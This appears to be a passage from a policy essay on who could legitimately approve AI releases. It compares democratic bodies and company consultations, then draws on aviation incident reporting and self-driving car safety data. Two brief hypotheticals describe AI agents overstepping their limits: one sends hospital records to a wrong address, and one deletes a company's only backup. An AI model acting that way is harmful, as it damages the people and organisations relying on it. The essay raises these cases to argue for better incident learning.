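Bystanders can't individually refuse an AI release, so only a body acting on their behalf could refuse or agree to it for them. The plausible candidates are a legislature, a regulator acting under a statute, a referendum, a citizens' assembly and a consultation run by the AI company itself. They can be compared by whether they include the people exposed to the risk, whether those taking part understand what they are deciding and can say no, and whether anyone can reverse the decision if it turns out badly.

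### Five bodies that might decide

A legislature answers to nearly every adult citizen, including people who don't know that an AI system could harm them. Its members can call witnesses, take advice and pass a law forbidding a model's release. But in most countries a company doesn't need their permission to release a model, so the public is exposed whenever lawmakers do nothing. As with tacit consent, this inaction is hard to interpret, because members may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or never discussed it. Legislatures can also tighten or loosen rules they have already passed. The European Union, for example, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

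A regulator can review each release individually. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has examined the trial results, and the agency can withdraw its approval later. Its officials also see confidential data that voters can't. But nobody elected them, and the public takes part mostly by commenting on draft rules, for which companies have far more time and money than bystanders do. A regulator's right to expose people to a risk therefore comes from its statute. If the statute requires only that AI be "safe", officials end up deciding how many injuries are too many. The US Commerce Department said no to Claude Fable 5 using an export-control power, which is an odd basis for deciding how much risk Americans should bear from a chatbot.

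Voters can refuse a technology directly. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against switching on a completed nuclear power station, and it never opened. The closest American equivalent for AI came on 3 November 2026. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that voters in ten states considered nearly 40 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, and that only one result pleased the industry. Other outlets' counts were 41 and at least 45. Citizens, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures.

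These voters included the people who would live beside the buildings, and they could say no. It is less clear how well informed they were. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that construction in Harwood, North Dakota, began less than a month after the town's 800 or so residents heard about the project. The leader of the campaign for restrictions there said that, given the town's ballot wording, "even I would've voted no". Such votes can also be hard to reverse. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), one Kansas measure sets a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can lift it. In any case, these votes were about buildings, and a town that keeps a data centre off its land is just as exposed to the models running in the next county.

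A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss it over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Its members usually learn much more than voters do, but they can't refuse anything themselves, so the assembly's effect depends largely on what politicians do next. After an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the abortion law, the government held a referendum in 2018 and voters approved the change by about two to one. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a 150-member climate assembly's proposals unfiltered, but his government later weakened or dropped many of them.

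Assemblies are also small. If one person in a hundred has a medical condition that makes an AI system especially dangerous to them, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including nobody with it. The organisers can correct for this only if they already know which groups are in danger.

A company can consult people in many countries within weeks, but it chooses the question and the participants, and it decides what to do with the answers.

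| Body | Includes the exposed | Informed | Can say no | Can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Citizens, through representatives | Through hearings and advisers | Yes, by passing a law | Yes, but slowly |
| Regulator under statute | Indirectly, through the statute and public comments | Yes, including on confidential tests | Yes, if the statute allows it | Yes, if it can order withdrawal |
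| Referendum | Voters in the area | Depends on the campaign and the wording | Yes | Often only by another vote |
| Citizens' assembly | A small random group | Yes, on the question it receives | No, it recommends | No, that is up to the government |
| Company consultation | Those the company invites | On what the company tells them | No | No, that is up to the company |

For ordinary releases, the best arrangement is probably for a legislature to set the limits and a regulator to apply them, because companies release models too often for a vote on each. Even then, the legislature and regulator can only withdraw permission for a release, which does little good once a developer has published the model's weights.

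### Learning that citizens control

The American philosopher John Dewey offered a useful way to decide whom such bodies should answer to. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined a public as the people who are indirectly affected by others' dealings, seriously enough that somebody needs to look after the consequences. If a company sells a customer access to a model and the customer uses it for fraud, the victims are outside the deal but belong to the public in Dewey's sense.

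Dewey thought a democracy should treat its policies as working hypotheses and revise them in light of their consequences. Iterative deployment resembles this, but Dewey also cared a good deal about who observes the consequences. He wrote that a shoemaker knows best how to mend a shoe, but the wearer knows best where it pinches. By that standard, a developer needs to hear from the people its product affects, however quickly it fixes faults by itself. The maker of an AI tutor may record a success when pupils use it every evening, while their parents notice that the children can no longer start an essay by themselves.

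The journalist Walter Lippmann, whose books Dewey was partly answering, doubted that ordinary people had the time or knowledge to hold a useful opinion on every public question. His doubt applies to AI, where even specialists struggle to keep up. Dewey could accept much of Lippmann's argument because he expected experts to establish the facts and the public to say which consequences mattered, which people can do without knowing how a language model works.

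Elizabeth Anderson, another American philosopher, developed Dewey's idea in "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006), where she asks why democracies should be any good at solving problems. One well-known answer is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. But if each has only a 45 percent chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. With a new technology, it is hard to know which case applies. The theorem also assumes that people vote independently, and people who follow the same news don't.

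Anderson prefers Dewey's account because it also explains why democracies need discussion among people with different experiences, and ways to correct decisions after making them. Her example is village groups that managed forests in South Asia. The groups largely excluded women, who gathered much of the firewood and knew the forest well, and made rules that many women could not follow. The men could have kept voting without discovering the problem. Anderson argues that elections, petitions, protests and a free press help a government find out what it got wrong, so people who lose a vote should keep objecting.

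In "A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism" (1998), the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel turned similar ideas into a plan for government. Local bodies would be free to try their own solutions, provided that they stated their goals, measured their progress and shared the results. A national body would compare the results and use the best of them to raise the minimum standard for everyone. For example, one town could limit AI tutors in its schools to teaching reading, while another could ban them for children under twelve. The plan suits local problems, but it would help much less with a model that criminals anywhere can use against people in every town, because voting to keep the model out of a town's schools wouldn't protect its residents from those criminals.

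### People outside the deciding country

The plan also leaves out people abroad, and none of the national bodies gives them a vote. Their own governments can give them some protection, as when Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. But a government can't keep out an attack launched with a foreign model, so its people still depend on decisions made in other countries.

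Environmental law offers a partial precedent. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty among mostly European countries, a country planning something like a nuclear power station must notify any neighbouring country the project could seriously affect, and give the public there the same chance to comment as its own citizens. The neighbours cannot veto the project. A similar duty for AI would have to cover almost every country, since nobody can say where a model's victims will live. But a government could at least publish the safety evidence for a release and accept comments from abroad.

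In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore proposes a more ambitious plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. People would then discuss the resulting draft with one another online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in each country, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. The outcome would have no legal force, much like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but she hopes that ignoring it would damage governments' reputations.

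Landemore admits that the chatbots' users may not be representative and that the models summarising their answers have values of their own. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected those constitutions instead of throwing them out. This is a good reason not to demand perfection before starting. But the excluded women had a justified complaint at the time, and so would people left out of a chatbot consultation, including many of the bystanders.

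### What AI companies have asked

Companies have consulted the public several times, usually about how their models should behave. One early exercise was about risk. For *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project asked a thousand Americans, selected to match the national population, what they wanted to be sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". Over two weeks in June 2023, they answered by choosing between pairs of statements or adding their own. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them.

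The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand what these systems are and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. The second was that there should be enough regulation to make AI good for society. A call to remove regulations and let the technology "run wild" came last. Two statements about studying AI's harms after release ranked 22nd and 33rd, both in the top quarter. One of them specified that such checks should happen after release and "not just before".

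That is support for learning from use if developers test first, but not agreement to be exposed. Nobody asked the participants whether OpenAI should release anything, and it was difficult for them to object to the whole enterprise. The organisers removed statements they could not act on, giving as an example the view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". This was a reasonable way to collect ideas for safety tests, but it meant that participants could not have used the exercise to refuse exposure.

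In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and described work it was already doing. It promised to pursue research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but gave no dates and did not offer to change or delay a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes grants of $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop democratic ways of deciding rules for AI. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next.

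One of the ten teams adapted a method from Taiwan, where online discussions have fed into government decisions. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least 70 percent of voters agreed on 307 of the 389 statements about general priorities for AI. When a group of young people discussed how AI should handle conflicts between human rights and local culture, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level. People who agree that AI should be safe and transparent may well disagree about whether to release a particular model. The team noted that, unlike in Taiwan, no decision depended on the result, and asked OpenAI to connect future discussions to decision-making power.

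After the grants, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to use public input in shaping its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports its first full attempt. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80 percent agreement. It adopted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements, deferred some and rejected others. The participants didn't get to check the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledged that such an automated process may not offer enough legitimacy, and said it was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in its document.

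Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. It led to real changes in the rules for chatbots, which is more than many consultations achieve. But it gave people no way to say they would rather OpenAI had waited six months.

Other companies have a similar record. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard version. Landemore notes that a small internal team, with some outside experts, nevertheless wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. For *Going public*, Groves (2023) interviewed 12 people, most of them working on public participation inside AI companies, and found that the companies used it only occasionally. Staff working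 on participation lacked resources and were often cut off from the teams that built the products. Groves also describes Sherry Arnstein's ladder, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people. The exercises above rank as consultations, some way below sharing a decision.

### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass people until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement does not specify who would decide when the public had bought in, or how they would decide.

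Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published at about the same time, reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, who read short descriptions of the main terms before answering. About 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI, at least for now. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure includes 30 percent who said it should never be developed and 34 percent who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible.

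The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Fortune (2025) reported. He counts everyone outside the 5 percent as an opponent of the race, including people who may have been unsure. Since the institute was campaigning for a ban, it helps to compare its poll with polls by organisations that weren't.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it too slow. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans also said it was too fast. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of adults said neither could be trusted, which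 is a problem for the idea that a legislature could speak for them.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October. Two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, while 22 percent said it was doing about the right amount. Fifty-seven percent called AI's effect on society bad and 42 percent called it good, but 50 percent called its effect on themselves good and 49 percent called it bad. So a fair number of people must think AI benefits them while harming society, and their continued use of it doesn't show that they accept how companies release it.

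### Risks people choose and risks others choose for them

Research on other technologies helps explain these answers. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used people's existing behavior to estimate what risks they accept. He compared the death rates of activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as having electricity, that bring the same benefit.

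Starr's method assumes that if society has put up with a risk for a long time, people find it acceptable. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" by asking 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power and vaccination. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, so the fact that society had long tolerated these risks didn't mean they approved. They did allow more risk where they saw more benefit, and they set a stricter standard for involuntary risks. Their judgments also depended on whether a risk was familiar, well understood and within their control. The sample is too small and unusual to settle what everybody thinks, but AI's risks are unfamiliar, poorly understood and hard to control, at least for bystanders.

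People can also dislike the idea of a test. "Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments" (Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to remember the safety steps for inserting a tube into a vein. Most people thought it was fine for him to print the steps on every doctor's badge, or to put them on a poster in every room. But many objected if he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which saved more lives.

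Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, however, found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worse of the two policies in it. The aversion to experiments may depend on the case, or on how researchers measure it. People can also have good reasons to object, since an experiment may reveal that those in charge don't know what works. But if Meyer and colleagues are right, a company could meet less resistance by releasing an AI tutor to every school than by trying it in a few towns and comparing the results, even though the company would expose more children and learn less.

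### Why a poll can't give permission

Surveys are good evidence of whether the public accepts something. Nearly two-thirds of Americans say the pace of AI is too fast, which counts against any claim that the public is happy with it. But even if the figures were reversed, no company could treat them as permission.

Respondents usually give a quick opinion about AI in general. They don't see a particular model's test results or release terms, and they can't attach conditions, such as requiring the developer to stop if it finds a certain kind of harm. Random selection makes 2,140 people a good guide to what the country thinks, but it doesn't give them the authority to act for everyone else that an election gives a parliament. And if opinions can change from day to day, as OpenAI's grant teams found, permission based on a poll might lose public support within days.

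For the same reasons, public opposition in polls doesn't amount to a ban. The 64 percent who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast have given Congress a reason to act, and Anderson would count their answers as feedback a democracy needs. But a poll can't itself slow AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes one respondent, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving lorries to take his job: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

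## What made learning from incidents work in aviation, and where has it failed?

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from its failures. Much of the American reporting system dates from a crash in Virginia on 1 December 1974. TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, when a controller cleared it for approach. The captain took this to mean he could descend to 1,800 feet at once, though that altitude was safe only closer to the airport. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one of the routes in, discussed it with his crew, and decided the lower figure applied. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board, according to Werfelman (2024).

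### The warnings before the crash

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported the incident through a programme United had recently started, which let pilots report hazards anonymously and without punishment.

According to the November 1975 report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, the airline then contacted the control tower at Dulles and asked several of its own pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airline sent its crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before descending, but TWA's crews didn't get it. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in NASA's newsletter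 CALLBACK, adds that there was no generally accepted way to pass such warnings to the whole industry.

The FAA had received other warnings, although people usually describe this as a case of one warning not being shared widely enough. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970, TWA itself wrote to the FAA that confusion over these clearances could be disastrous. That December, the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstandings and promising to put the instruction in their handbooks, but it cancelled the notice the following June. It was still corresponding with the Air Force ten days after the crash.

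Airlines had no way to tell each other about near misses, and no one was required to act on a warning. The first problem was easier to fix.

### Reporting to someone who can't punish you

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. In May 1975, the FAA announced a programme to protect people who reported hazards. It then asked NASA to collect the reports, since people would speak more freely to a body with no power over their licences. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

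Anyone can file a report online or by post, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They group reports about the same event and sometimes phone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved. The reporter gets back the part of the form with their name on it as a receipt, and the analysts destroy the original report. The reports they choose for closer analysis go into a database that anyone can search.

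If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, the analysts send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They issue bulletins for urgent hazards and notices for others, and discuss some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. Many alerts concern mundane problems. After one in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather. By the end of that year, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

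The FAA also gives people a reason to report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the agency won't use a report to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The pilot must have broken the rule unintentionally and have no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

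The drawback of this arrangement is that NASA can alert the FAA, airlines and airports to a hazard but can't make them act. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS doesn't demand repairs or check whether anyone has made them, because even a slight appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. In its first quarter, ASRS sent out 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

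### Investigating without assigning blame

Accident investigators work under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, issues the annex. Under its rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each country must have an independent investigating authority, which should be able to "withstand political or other interference or pressure", as quoted in AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023).

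After a crash, police can still prosecute and families can still sue, but in separate proceedings. The annex also limits the disclosure of investigation records, such as cockpit recordings. Without such limits, a mechanic who had fitted the wrong part would have good reason to say as little as possible, and the investigators might never learn that it looked like the right one.

The annex also covers near misses. It defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and states that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". By that definition, the United flight was as important to investigate as the TWA crash.

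The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, but a country whose citizens died can send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, that expert may visit the site, see the factual information that the lead country releases, and receive the final report. Foreign victims of an AI system have no comparable right.

These rules don't always protect an investigation. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO decided to tighten the annex after recent crashes that may have been attacks. ICAO was concerned about whether safety investigators had been able to work independently and finish their investigations.

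### How much safer flying became

Airliners had about six fatal accidents per million flights in 1970 and about one per two million in 2019, according to the Aviation Safety Network, which tracks crashes. In "Airline safety: Still getting better?" (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, it was one for every 13.7 million, about a 39-fold drop.

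Nobody can say what share of this improvement came from reporting, because too much else changed. Engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and airliners got collision-warning equipment. AOPA, an American pilots' association, credits the safety gains since the TWA crash to clearer communication with controllers and to devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The investigation of that crash contributed to both changes, but neither required a voluntary reporting system. Accident rates were also falling before ASRS existed.

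The number of incident reports doesn't help show how well aviation learned from them. NASA received about 400 a month at first and more than 8,800 a month in 2023, while flying became much safer. More reports may mean more hazards or more people willing to report them. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on how often something appears in the database.

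Voluntary reporting seems to have produced thousands of warnings, many of which led to small repairs, and it probably matters more now that there are few crashes to learn from. The larger gains came from a combination of better equipment, training and accident investigation. Aviation has also never relied only on learning from use, since a regulator must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers.

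### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that kept pushing the aircraft's nose down as the pilots tried to climb. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

As in 1974, there had been a near miss. The day before, the same aircraft had the same fault on its way to Jakarta, but that crew regained control and landed. They left some of the most important symptoms out of the aircraft's log, and the plane took off again the next morning.

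The authorities learned quickly at first. On 7 November, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond to the fault. FlightGlobal reports that on 3 December the agency completed a risk analysis, which found that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. The analysis assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which works out to as many as one crash every three years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing total deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

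The decision is a little easier to understand given how few of the aircraft were in service. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 45 years, the fleet of fewer than 400 then flying would have had only about a 1 percent chance of a crash in the next three months. But one had already crashed within 18 months of the model entering service, which was a good reason to doubt such a low figure. The FAA also had to weigh that 1 percent against grounding the aircraft for a few months. The passengers bearing the risk knew nothing about the estimate.

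The FAA's information was also incomplete. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA, according to the *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor flying.

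That explanation suited Boeing, which had less reason to change the design or the training if the pilots were at fault. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX if Southwest's pilots could not fly it interchangeably with the older 737, and the committee found that avoiding simulator training was central to the programme.

The regulator can also fail when nobody hides anything. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come extremely close to each other there 85 times in just over three years. The records existed before the collision, but the FAA hadn't recognised the pattern or moved the helicopters.

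### When organisations learn from failure

In "Failing to Learn?" (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the record of orbital rocket launches, beginning in 1957, to examine whether an organisation's past successes and failures predicted the outcome of its next launch. Past failures reduced the risk of another failure more than past successes did, and their effect lasted longer.

This supports the idea that organisations learn things from failures that they don't learn from successes. But rockets are an unusually good subject, because everyone can see whether a satellite has reached orbit. Most of these launches also carried no people, so organisations could learn from failures that mainly cost them money. The study is also a good argument for letting systems fail where they can't hurt anyone.

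In "Learning from Complexity" (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose earlier problems had more varied causes later had fewer accidents, though mainly among specialist airlines. They suggest that varied causes make people look harder for an explanation, while a run of similar incidents makes it easy to blame the pilot. The FAA's first reaction to the Lion Air crash is an example of blaming the pilot.

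Near misses can make people bolder. In "How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk" (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped disaster only by luck as when it succeeded without a near miss. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm was likely. Those who heard that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage.

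These were hypothetical decisions, but Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar pattern among US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses.

Overlooked near misses are a serious problem for staged release. If an agent sends a hospital's patient records to a wrong address that happens not to exist, the developer may record no incident and widen access. To learn from the error, someone has to ask what would have happened if the address had been real.

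### Harms that nobody reports

Medicine has collected reports of side effects for decades but has had much less success than aviation in getting people to send them. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in "Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions" (2006). In the median study, 94 percent of the side effects went unreported.

A pilot usually knows when he has descended too early, and reporting it can save his licence. To report a drug's side effect, a doctor first has to suspect the drug, which is difficult when the patient was already ill. She then has to find time to fill in a form, and she gets little in return.

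AI could easily have the same problem. In the earlier example, an assistant's advice about medicines kills ten people. If each death had a 6 percent chance of being reported, there would be a 54 percent chance that none were, and the developer might conclude that the assistant was safe.

Reports are also of little use if the people who need them can't read them. In 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that the US Food and Drug Administration had let makers of certain medical devices file reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database closed to the public, which had received more than a million reports since 2016. A surgeon who checked the public database before choosing a stapler could have missed most of the stapler's known problems.

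### Does general-purpose AI meet the conditions?

These cases suggest what it takes to learn from incidents. Somebody has to recognise a failure and have a reason to report it. An investigator who doesn't answer to the company has to be able to see the evidence, and somebody with the power to change or stop the system has to act on it in time. The lesson also has to reach others with the same problem while it still applies to the systems they use.

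Failures are easier to recognise in aviation than in AI because airlines repeat similar operations millions of times. An approach to Dulles is much the same whoever is flying, so crews can tell when one goes wrong and investigators can count how often that happens. People use the same chatbot to plan dinner and to decide whether to leave a marriage, and its bad advice may look like good advice. Pilots also have their own lives at stake, while someone using an AI agent may never see the harm it does to a bystander.

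Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested criteria for spotting serious AI incidents on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a cyberattack, but less well for harms that build up across many people, such as psychological harm from chatbots, because there is no single event to investigate. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking how common such harms are and responding to abnormal changes, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to count.

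AI does have one advantage over aviation, which is that a developer can keep a complete record of what a system did and run the same request a thousand times to see how often it fails. Crash investigators can't rerun a flight with the same aircraft and crew. AI that does one narrow job, such as driving a car, is also more like aviation because it repeats similar operations.

A second difference is that airliners change slowly. The MAX may fly for 45 years, so what Boeing learned in 2019 will protect passengers for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and OpenAI admits that lessons from one model are not definitive for the next. But developers can make repairs faster. The MAX was grounded in America for 20 months, while a developer can change or withdraw a model on its own computers within days. Lessons about how people use AI should also outlast any one model. If an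 agent deletes a company's only backup, the company should stop giving agents permission to delete backups, whichever model it uses next.

General-purpose AI has no established equivalent of the NTSB. OpenAI investigated its July episode itself and published its own account. An outside investigator would need the system's logs and test results, which the company controls. The 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a manufacturer decide which test results to share.

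It would also be hard to copy the FAA's offer to pilots. The FAA can forgive violations because it can punish them. AI companies still largely set their own rules, so a regulator has little to forgive. The people who know most about AI failures are often employees, who have more to fear from their employer than from the government. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend protection for whistleblowers as well as a system for reporting harm, and think existing regulators could deal with some of the risks such a system uncovers. That would help, provided those regulators act on the reports faster than the FAA did in the 1970s.

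Airlines have a strong shared interest in safety, because a crash can make people afraid to fly with any of them. FAA's *NASA Reporting* calls the involvement of the whole industry, through an advisory committee, a major factor in the success of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AI companies have a similar interest up to a point, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But a detailed report on an AI incident could reveal a company's methods to its competitors or show criminals how to repeat an attack, while an aviation warning about the position of a mountain carries neither risk. AI developers may therefore need to share some lessons privately until they have fixed the fault, as security researchers often do with software. In the meantime, bystanders would have to trust that the companies were fixing it.

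## What have self-driving cars on public roads taught?

Driverless cars are probably the best-measured case of companies improving AI by using it among the public. Passengers choose to ride in them, but nearby pedestrians, cyclists and drivers never agreed to take part. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service and reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

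### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

In 2016, when Google had 55 self-driving test cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. The confidence C that a fleet with no deaths after n miles is at least as safe as human drivers is then

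C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

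This is the best case because it assumes that nobody dies. The table adds harder cases. Kalra and Paddock give the first and third figures, and the other two follow from their method.

| What the testers want to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The death rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion |
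| Cars that are in fact 10 percent safer than human drivers are safer | About 22 billion |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to compare injury rates. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could show by test driving alone, before release, that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and their figures support the developers' argument for learning from use.

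Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, but they have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo could hardly have prevented that death, but the human death rate also includes crashes that one of the drivers could not have prevented. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

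### Releasing cars that are only slightly safer

If nobody can be sure beforehand, a government has to decide how much safety to require. RAND's 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*, by Kalra and her colleague David Groves, compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the 500 scenarios they modelled, waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

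Early self-driving cars save some lives while better ones are still in development. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of 35,200 American road deaths a year. If cars that were 10 percent safer than human drivers did a tenth of the driving, they would save about 350 of those lives. The larger gain comes from learning, because cars released sooner can also improve sooner, as RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains.

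The argument assumes, among other things, that somebody can tell whether the cars are 10 percent safer. That would take about 22 billion miles of driving by Kalra's earlier method. Waymo added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need more than a century. A regulator would instead have to judge from injuries and simulations and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

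The cars must also replace human driving rather than add to it. If they are 10 percent safer, 11 percent more driving cancels the benefit. The public must also keep tolerating them after the first deaths. If an early crash led to a ban, releasing the cars early could delay safer versions.

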